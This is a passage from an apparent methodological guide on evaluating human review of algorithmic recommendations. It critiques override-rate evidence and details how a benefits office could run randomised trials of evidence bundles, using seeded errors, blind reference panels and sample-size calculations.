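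The tool displayed a score and no explanation, so explanations didn't vary here either. But staff could open the county's own records, which still held the correct history when the tool was using a wrong one. These records served the same purpose as the bank statements on the third screen. Many of the staff had also learned to read them before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues see both the access to records and this experience as probable reasons for the good result, but they had no comparison group without the records.

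They can imagine an explanation helping or harming. If the tool had listed its inputs, someone might have noticed that they were wrong, but staff might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

### An override rate without any reviewers

The override rates in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) come from a formula, and no clinician reviewed any of the recommendations. The rate was 73.9% for diagnoses with minimal transparency and 49.3% for those with moderate transparency, from which Yu and colleagues conclude that more explainability improved clinicians' trust. An organisation deciding whether to add explanations can't use these rates as evidence of how clinicians would respond to them.

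The study used hospital records of 6,689 cases of heart and circulatory disease. Qwen 2.5, a language model, read the records and proposed a diagnosis. It also rated its own confidence and how clearly it could explain its reasoning, and the second rating became the "transparency level". The formula then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = (weight × confidence) + (weight × similarity) + (weight × length)

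Similarity measured how close the proposed diagnosis was to the one already in the patient's record. The length component gave higher scores to diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The formula counted a diagnosis as overridden if its score fell below a threshold. Both the weights and the threshold depended on the transparency level.

Take a single diagnosis with a confidence component of 0.70, a similarity of 0.30 and a length component of 1, and change nothing except the transparency label:

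| Transparency label | Calculation | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 1 | 0.53 | 0.70 | Overridden |
| Moderate | 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | Overridden |
| High | 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 1 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Accepted |

The patient and the wording of the diagnosis are the same in all three rows. The last row has a different result because the researchers decided in advance to make the formula more lenient when the model rated itself as transparent. They wanted a stricter standard for poorly explained diagnoses. But because they built the link between transparency and the result into the formula, the results are not evidence of that link.

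The transparency rating came from the model that wrote the diagnosis, and no person judged whether the reasoning was clear. The rating was also so closely tied to confidence that the model's top category combined high explainability with high confidence. More than half of the minimal-transparency diagnoses (85 of 157) fell in the lowest confidence band, compared with about 2% of the moderate-transparency ones. The formula overrode nearly everything in that band. If the minimal group had matched the moderate group's mix of confidence levels, its override rate would have been about 55%, and the gap between the two groups would have shrunk from 25 percentage points to about six. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between minimal and moderate transparency within any one confidence band.

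The formula is even less like a clinician because it uses similarity. It compares the proposal with the diagnosis the hospital had already recorded, so it has partial access to the reference answer. A doctor reviewing a recommendation about a new patient has no final diagnosis to compare it with.

Yu and colleagues also report that their repeated adjustments to the formula's settings reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%. A lower threshold always produces fewer overrides, even if every additional diagnosis it lets through is wrong.

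Some of the printed counts disagree with the percentages. The text gives 99 overrides among the 157 minimal-transparency diagnoses, which would be 63%, while the contingency table gives 116, which matches the reported 73.9%. For the highest confidence band, the text gives 390 overrides out of 2,298, which would be 17%, but reports 1.7%. The overall total of 2,227 overrides allows only 40 in that band, so the percentages are probably right and the counts misprinted. Even with corrected counts, the figures describe an acceptance rule and contain no evidence about how people respond to explanations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model rated its own transparency, and they plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians.

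### What a falling override rate may mean

Suppose the benefits office introduces evidence bundles in March, and by September its override rate has fallen from 12% to 8%. The system may have become more accurate, or the cases may have become easier, for instance because the office now sends complicated ones to a specialist team. Caseworkers may be choosing their overrides better, as the office hopes, or they may be reviewing less. The table gives invented figures for each possibility, per 1,000 recommendations.

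| | Wrong recommendations | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Missed errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 12% overridden | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 90% |
| Better system or easier cases | 25 | 15 | 65 | 10 | 92.5% |
| Better review | 100 | 70 | 10 | 30 | 96% |
| Less review | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 90% |

In the "less review" row, caseworkers read two-thirds of the files as carefully as before and approve the remaining third unread. The system is right 90% of the time, so final accuracy doesn't change, but 20 more claimants wrongly lose their benefit.

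"Less review" can also mean that caseworkers read the file and then hesitate to act on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before re-election votes, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. She suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps because a release that goes badly is easier to defend when the algorithm also favoured it. If a manager starts asking caseworkers to justify every override in the same month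 that the bundles arrive, that could lower the override rate in the same way.

Other approval logs can be read in the same ways. If doctors dismiss fewer warnings from a prescribing system, the warnings may have improved, or the doctors may have given up questioning them. If people approve nearly every action an AI agent asks permission to take, the requests may be harmless, or the users may have stopped reading them.

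To find out whether the system improved, the office can run the old and new versions on the same past cases with reference answers. If the system never changed, or both versions make the same number of mistakes, the office should check whether the cases changed. For that it needs the type of claim, the amount at stake and how each case reached the caseworker, all recorded before anyone reviewed the case. It should also compare each caseworker's earlier and later override rates, because the overall rate will fall if the people who override most have left.

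The office again has to audit accepted recommendations to tell whether caseworkers are reviewing better or reviewing less. In a random sample of 300, the auditors would expect to find about 3 errors if the system or the cases had improved, 10 if the review had improved, and 20 if caseworkers were reviewing less. When the system improves, caseworkers have fewer errors to find, so the share of their overrides that are correct falls from 50% to 19%. The auditors could mistake this for a decline in the caseworkers' judgement, although it is as good as before.

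Records of how long each file stayed open, and which documents the caseworker looked at, are easier to collect than reference answers but harder to interpret. A caseworker who spends two minutes instead of six may have found the January transfer at once because the bundle marked it, or she may have skipped the bank statements. Seeded errors would help distinguish these cases. Appeals are another source, but claimants who wrongly keep their benefits have no reason to appeal. Successful appeals can therefore reveal some of the errors that caseworkers missed, but not overrides that wrongly let claimants keep their benefits.

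## How to measure the effect of an explanation or evidence bundle

The benefits office can't determine the effect of evidence bundles from a log if it selected which cases got them. It can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some caseworkers to see bundles and then scoring all caseworkers' decisions against reference answers. This design assumes the same workload as before, with 1,000 recommended suspensions a month, of which 100 are wrong.

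### Could the material help at all?

A trial takes months, so the office should first check whether the material contains anything useful that the recommendation and the caseworker lack. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this check into a calculation. They describe a decision by its possible actions, the possible true states, how common each state is, and a score for each action in each state. They then calculate the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how each piece of information relates to the true state and always picks the best action. Nobody with the same information can do better on average. If R is that ideal score, Guo and colleagues define three values:

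theoretic value = R(case features) − R(no case information)

human-complementary value = R(case features) − R(people's own decisions)

behavioural value = people's actual score with the explanation − their actual score without it

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by telling cases apart. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people don't already achieve in their own decisions. An office can estimate both from past cases, but it needs a trial to measure the behavioural value.

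Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the case features and the recommendation doesn't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. A list of inputs can therefore help only a caseworker who hasn't made full use of them. The January transfer can add information because the system ignores outgoing payments, so the transfer isn't among those inputs. But it is in Ana's full file, so the bundle only saves time for a caseworker who would read the whole file anyway.

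Suppose the office takes 1,000 past recommendations with reference answers and looks for one sign in the bank records: an earlier payment to the same person for the same total. It finds the sign in 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and in 9 of the 900 right ones. Caseworkers had overridden 60 wrong and 60 right recommendations. An ideal decision-maker who knew both the sign and the caseworker's decision would act as follows, if a missed error counts five times as much as a wrong override:

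| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations | Best action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 60 | 9 | Override | 9 |
| Sign absent, caseworker overrode | 24 | 59 | Override | 59 |
| Sign absent, caseworker accepted | 16 | 832 | Accept | 80 |

The total loss is 148, compared with 260 for the caseworkers' decisions alone. The sign could therefore reduce the loss by up to 112 units per 1,000 cases, which is enough to justify a trial. Adding the list of inputs to the calculation leaves the loss at 260 if the list looks the same for right and wrong recommendations, as it does in the two versions of Ana's case.

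The calculation can go wrong if the office feeds in whole documents. Every bank statement is unique, so each one occurs with only one answer and seems to predict that answer perfectly. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had held back. An office could instead use a short list of yes-or-no features. It should also test whether adding caseworkers' decisions improves a prediction that already uses all the recorded features. If it does, the caseworkers know something that isn't in the records.

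Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from two earlier studies. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and similar examples and heatmaps contained much of what they had missed. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Nearly all the explanations there contained almost nothing that people's own decisions lacked. The measured effects fit these calculations:

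| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, heatmap | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews, similar examples | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews, random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews, four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 | – |
| Beer reviews, four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 | – |

Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit in the book and beer reviews before anyone ran the study. But they made the calculation after the results were known, so the method still needs to be tested on a study that hasn't been run yet.

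They also disagree with Fok and Weld, who hold that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people check the answer. A statement that the system is often wrong about payments between friends doesn't help a caseworker check the answer in Ana's case, but it could still lead the caseworker to rely more on what Ana told her on the phone. The office should therefore use the calculation to rank candidates for a trial. A result of zero is a reason to test something else first, but it doesn't prove that the material is useless.

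### Six versions of the screen

Even random highlights raised accuracy by seven points, perhaps because explanations of any kind made people follow the AI more often. A trial without a placebo would credit the content of an explanation with this effect. A full trial for the benefits office has six arms:

| Arm | On the screen | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendation alone | – | – |
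| 2 | Recommendation and rationale | Arm 6 | The effect of the argument itself |
| 3 | Recommendation and evidence bundle | Arm 1 | The effect of the bundle |
| 4 | Recommendation, rationale and bundle | Arm 3 | Whether the rationale adds to the bundle's effect or undoes it |
| 5 | Evidence bundle, no recommendation | Arm 3 | The influence of the recommendation |
| 6 | Recommendation and placebo text | Arm 1 | The effect of having any text there |

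Caseworkers in every arm can open the full file, as they can now. Arm 4 matters because in Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to links removed most of the gain in catching errors. Caseworkers in arm 5 see no recommendation to override, so the office compares each of their decisions with the hidden recommendation.

The placebo should be as long as the rationale and appear in the same place. Random sentences about Ana would mislead a caseworker deciding a real case, so the office needs text that is true but uninformative, such as a general description of how the system scans bank payments.

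If the office can run only two arms, it should compare the recommendation alone with the recommendation plus the exact bundle it plans to introduce. That comparison can show whether the bundle works, but not why.

### Randomising caseworkers or cases

The office could assign each case to an arm at random, so that every caseworker works with all six screens. This compares each caseworker with herself, so differences in how careful caseworkers are don't distort the results. But what she learns in one arm can carry over to the others. A caseworker who has seen a few bundles with repaid loans will start looking for earlier outgoing payments when the screen shows only a recommendation. This improves her performance in arm 1 and makes the bundle look less useful than it is.

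Von Felten and colleagues recorded this kind of drift in people's first judgements. Each participant diagnosed 60 patients with each AI model. With the dengue-heavy model, participants increasingly chose dengue even before they saw the advice for that patient. With the balanced model, their first judgements moved away from dengue. The screens had changed how people judged new cases unaided, and randomising by case can't prevent such changes from carrying over between arms.

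Randomising by caseworker prevents most carry-over, although colleagues in different arms may still talk to each other. It requires a larger trial, because one unusually careful caseworker can skew the results of a whole arm. The office can reduce this risk by grouping caseworkers with similar past override rates and randomly assigning them to arms within each group. It also needs to assign cases at random. If difficult cases keep going to the same senior staff, the arms will differ in their cases as well as in what caseworkers see on screen.

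A staggered start is a reasonable alternative for a small office. All caseworkers begin with the recommendation alone and switch to the bundle on different, randomly chosen dates. Nobody switches back, so seeing bundles can't influence a caseworker's later work with the recommendation alone. The different dates help to separate the effect of the bundle from other changes over the same period.

Randomising by caseworker is the better choice for the benefits office. Caseworkers are supposed to learn from a bundle what to look for, so they will probably apply what they learn to cases without one. Randomising by case would suit a small change that involves little learning, such as moving a button.

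### Whether to ask for a first judgement

If a caseworker records her own decision before she sees the recommendation, the office can tell whether the advice changed her mind. Recording it first also changes how she works. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with clinical images, people who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

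Studies now routinely ask people for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their 2026 review used a protocol with several steps, usually starting with this judgement, while four showed everything at once (some did both). Results from a multi-step protocol may not carry over to an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

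*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) mentions a compromise in which people see the recommendation only when they ask for it. In a trial, this has the same problem as optional explanations, because caseworkers will ask more often about difficult cases.

The main trial should therefore show caseworkers everything at once, because the office wants to know what will happen in practice. Arm 5 already shows what caseworkers decide from the evidence without advice. If the office also wants to know how often the recommendation changes individual caseworkers' minds, it can ask a separate group to record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, and keep their results out of the main comparison.

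### Reference answers from a blind panel

Three experienced caseworkers who take no other part in the trial can supply the reference answers. Each works alone from the full bank records and the rule, and writes down a decision before discussing the case. The office hides the recommendation from them because it could influence them as it influences the reviewers, and hides the bundle because it could be missing the January statement. It also hides the reviewing caseworker's decision.

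To hide the system's recommendation from the panel, the office should delete it from each file and mix in a similar number of cases that the system didn't flag. If the panel receives only cases in which the system recommended suspension, every member will know the recommendation even when it has been deleted.

When the panel disagrees, the office should first look for a missing fact. It might ask Ana for a loan agreement or a message about the payments. If the members still disagree, they may be reading the rule differently, and someone with authority over the rule should settle its meaning for all such cases. The office should leave any cases that remain open out of the main result, report how many there were, and repeat the analysis twice, counting all of them first as right recommendations and then as wrong ones. If either repeat changes the conclusion, the trial hasn't settled the question.

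A simple majority vote is a poor substitute for this work because panel members can share a bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless ones. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them. A majority of seven missed even more. If each member is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

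*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.4, this gives 35%, and a majority of seven would be right only 29% of the time. More votes help only if members are right more than half the time, so adding members to a panel that rarely recognises repaid loans will not improve it.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a platform where 290 people labelled such images for prizes. They asked some participants how likely each image was to show a cancerous cell, and used images with known answers to correct the averaged estimates. When feedback reflected how rare cancerous cells really were, groups that gave yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of the cancerous cells, while the corrected estimates missed about 9%. The benefits office could likewise ask its panel for percentages and include some cases it has already settled beyond doubt. If the panel gives cases known to be repaid loans an average 60%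 chance of being undeclared income, its estimates need correcting or its members need training.

### Seeded errors and how often to use them

Real errors are rare, and the office learns about them only after the panel has finished its work. A seeded error is a recommendation known to be wrong, placed among ordinary cases. For example, the office can take a closed case in which the claimant proved that she had been repaid a loan, attach a recommendation to suspend, and put it in a caseworker's queue. The records should be genuine, and the bundle should come from the same program as the others. The office must intercept the decision so that it doesn't affect the claimant.

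Airports have used this method for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. The software gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. It also makes threats less rare, which matters because people miss more of what they rarely see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when about 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, gave fewer false alarms and looked at fewer objects before moving on.

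Seeding extra targets among ordinary cases changes the behaviour it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among shapes like an L. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, the share of displays with a T rose to 25%, and students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A later experiment suggested that students improved mainly because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback that followed the extra displays.

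In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same target, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the benefits office seeds only errors involving repaid loans, caseworkers may get better at spotting those and still miss errors involving a flatmate's share of the rent.

Epping and colleagues also found an increase in false alarms. On the labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. A third of all the images participants saw had known answers and came with feedback, and the researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among those from 20% to 50%. At 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but called more harmless cells cancerous. Their prizes depended on the images with known answers, which gave them an extra reason to adapt to the mix. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false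 alarms, probably because a T is unmistakable once someone has found it. Benefit cases are more like blood cells, since a payment from a friend can be ambiguous even after a close look. Frequent seeding at the office is therefore likely to produce more wrong overrides as well as more correct ones.

The experiment by von Felten and colleagues varied the mix of errors but not their frequency, so it can't show what happens when errors become more frequent. The researchers drew 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, which made both models 50% accurate on the cases participants saw. In earlier tests, the balanced model had been 81.9% accurate and the dengue-heavy one 73.2%. In the experiment, 39 of the 46 participants relied mainly on their own judgement with the dengue-heavy model, compared with seven with the balanced one. People's willingness to accept advice evidently depends on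 what the advice and its errors look like, as well as on the number of errors.

The office should match the mix of seeded errors to the mix of real ones as closely as it can, and keep seeded errors rare. If 10% of 1,000 recommendations are already wrong, adding 30 seeded errors raises the share to 12.6%. Adding 200 would raise it to 25% and make caseworkers unusually alert, so the trial would overstate how many errors they catch in normal work. The office should seed errors at the same rate in every arm of the trial and report results for real and seeded errors separately. It should tell caseworkers that it uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them.

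### What to count

The office should choose which outcomes to measure, and how to weight the two kinds of mistake, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a manager who likes the bundle could pick weights that make the bundle look good.

| Outcome | How to calculate it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-override share | Correct overrides ÷ all wrong recommendations | Primary outcome |
| Wrong-override share | Wrong overrides ÷ all right recommendations | Shows the cost of extra suspicion |
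| Cost-weighted loss | 5 × missed errors + wrong overrides, per 1,000 cases | Decides whether the bundle is worth keeping |
| Time | Minutes per case, including the work that follows an override | Shows what the bundle costs or saves in staff time |
| Calibration | Stated confidence in per cent compared with the share of decisions that are right | Shows whether stated confidence is justified |

The report should include the overall override rate only as a description of what happened, and should never use reviewers' confidence as the primary outcome. To measure calibration, the office can ask reviewers how confident they are, as a percentage, after a random sample of decisions. Sampling avoids slowing down every case.

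Each case counts toward its caseworker's arm of the trial, even if she never opened the bundle. Counting only cases with opened bundles would probably make the effect look larger, partly because careful caseworkers open more of them. An office deciding whether to pay for bundles also needs an estimate that includes the ones caseworkers don't read.

Most published studies don't cover everything on this list. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and only eight measured how often they rejected correct advice. Twenty of the studies relied on novices, seven used a simulated AI, and most measured reliance case by case rather than how it developed over time. The studies averaged 309 participants, but the office would learn more from a smaller trial with people who do the job every day.

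### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose caseworkers now catch 60% of wrong recommendations, and the office wants to be reasonably sure of noticing if a new screen reduces this to 45%. The usual standard is 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. If the drop is real, the trial will then detect it four times out of five. If there is no difference, it will wrongly report one in either direction 5% of the time. The number of wrong recommendations in each arm is

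n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for a 5% significance test and 80% power. Only one recommendation in ten is wrong, so the office needs about 1,700 cases per arm to get 170 wrong ones.

That would be enough if every decision came from a different person. Decisions by the same caseworker tend to be alike, so each further one adds less information. An intra-reviewer correlation of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in whether errors get caught comes from differences between caseworkers. With an average of 60%, their true catch rates would then vary with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If each caseworker reviews 20 wrong recommendations, the office must multiply the sample by

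1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

The office then needs about 332 wrong recommendations, or 3,320 cases, per arm, which is roughly 200 cases for each of 17 caseworkers. Spreading the work over more people reduces the number of cases needed. With five wrong recommendations per caseworker, the multiplier falls to 1.2 and each arm needs about 2,040 cases but 41 caseworkers.

Each arm has about 2,988 correct recommendations, or roughly 176 per caseworker. If the same correlation applies, they carry only about as much information as 300 independent decisions. The trial could then reliably detect a doubling of the wrong-override share, from 6.7% to about 13.5%, but could easily miss a smaller rise.

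Small effects require large samples to detect. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% would require about 1,530 wrong recommendations per arm, even before the adjustment for caseworkers. Making more comparisons also increases the sample required. If the office makes the five comparisons in the table of arms and lowers the threshold for each from 5% to 1%, the 170 per arm becomes about 253.

At 1,000 cases a month, a trial with two arms of 3,320 cases each would take nearly seven months, and one with six arms of that size would take 20. If each of the panel's three members spends 15 minutes per file, the two-arm trial also requires almost 5,000 hours of review, which few offices will pay for.

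A trial with closed cases takes much less of the panel's time. The panel spends 150 hours preparing one set of 200 cases, 20 of them with wrong recommendations, and all the caseworkers in every arm review that set. But the result depends on those 20 errors, and a bundle that suits them may do worse on others. Ten different sets would take 1,500 hours and represent the office's errors much better. Caseworkers may also behave differently if they know that no claimant is waiting, so the office should mix the closed cases into ordinary work where it can.

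### Deciding whether to keep the bundle

With 332 wrong recommendations per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the correct-override share will extend about ten percentage points in each direction. The office could therefore find "no significant difference" even if the bundle makes caseworkers miss quite a few more errors. It needs to decide in advance what it will do after an unclear result, because people who have spent a year building the bundle will be inclined to read such a result as a success.

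A written rule might look like this:

- Keep the bundle if the cost-weighted loss is significantly lower than with the recommendation alone, and the correct-override share has not fallen significantly.
- Withdraw it if the loss is significantly higher or the correct-override share has fallen significantly, however much staff time it saves.
- In all other cases, stay with the old screen and either extend the trial or change the bundle and test it again.

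The office should also name the person who will apply the rule. Ideally this is someone outside the team that built the bundle.

The benefit measured in a trial can shrink after launch, because caseworkers may read bundles carefully for three months and then stop, or a supplier may update the system so that it makes different errors. The office can keep a small random group of caseworkers on the old screen to distinguish changes in the bundle's effect from changes in the cases. It should keep auditing a random sample of accepted recommendations against blind reference answers. It should also keep seeding errors at the same frequency as in the trial, because caseworkers may become less alert if the seeds stop. When the system, the language model that writes rationales or the program that selects documents is updated, the office should repeat at least a short version of the trial with closed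 cases.

If the office seeds 30 errors a month, it will have 90 in a quarter. If caseworkers still catch 60% of them, they will catch about 54. The office could commit to suspending the bundle and investigating whenever caseworkers catch fewer than 45 in a quarter. Chance alone would trigger this in about 2% of quarters, and a real fall in the catch rate to 45% would trigger it in about 80%.
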